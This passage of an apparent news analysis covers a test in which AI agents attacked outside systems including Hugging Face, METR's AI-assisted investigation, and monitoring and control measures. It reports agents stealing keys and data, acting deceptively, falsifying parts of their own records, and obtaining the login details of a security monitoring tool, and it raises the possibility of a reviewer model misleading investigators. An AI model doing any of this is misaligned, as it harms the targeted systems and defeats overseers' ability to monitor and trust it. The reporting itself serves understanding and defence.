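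As CyberScoop points out, the automated defence still came too late to stop the attackers taking keys and private data, and steps that need human approval slow defenders down. The intrusion happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day. This suggests that part of the delay was the time it took to get a person to respond.

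Defenders can also have less freedom than attackers. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. It had to use GLM-5.2, an open model running on its own computers. OpenAI's agents did not face this obstacle because the company had switched off those safeguards for the test.

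METR's investigation shows that AI reviewers are valuable but have weaknesses. Its three investigators used about $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI eventually raised their limit to 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, the model could read 1,300 records of three million tokens each in about ten minutes. METR says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the available time without AI.

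But the AI reviewers made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another made up differences between two sets of records. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing, and one failed to make clear that an agent's action was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the two models involved in the attack, so METR couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators. Using another company's model as the reviewer would reduce that risk, though two models with similar training could share blind spots.

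OpenAI says the monitoring system it now uses, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is the company's own claim about an attack it had already studied, and the company doesn't give a false alarm rate. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 harmless agents in a week, staff would have 200 false alarms to check, which would take 100 hours at 30 minutes each. People who see hundreds of false alarms may well dismiss a real one, as OpenAI's staff in effect did in June, when there were far fewer false alarms.

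Preventing attacks depends less on speed. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and harness from its coding product could cut its models' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the original level. With 700 attackers, that would leave about seven, which may still be too many when a single agent can find a way in and share it with the others.

Another approach is to make the machine wait for the person. OpenAI already offers a mode in which a second model reviews risky actions before the agent takes them, and either blocks them or asks the user. It is also working on software that would alert staff and end a test if they don't respond quickly. If staff were slow to respond, the company would then lose some computing time, but the agents wouldn't get more time to attack.

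Such a system has to resist tampering by the agents it monitors. METR found that about 7% of the agents whose records it read had falsified parts of those records, though only in small experiments. On 19 July, agents inside OpenAI's systems obtained login details belonging to the company's security monitoring tool.
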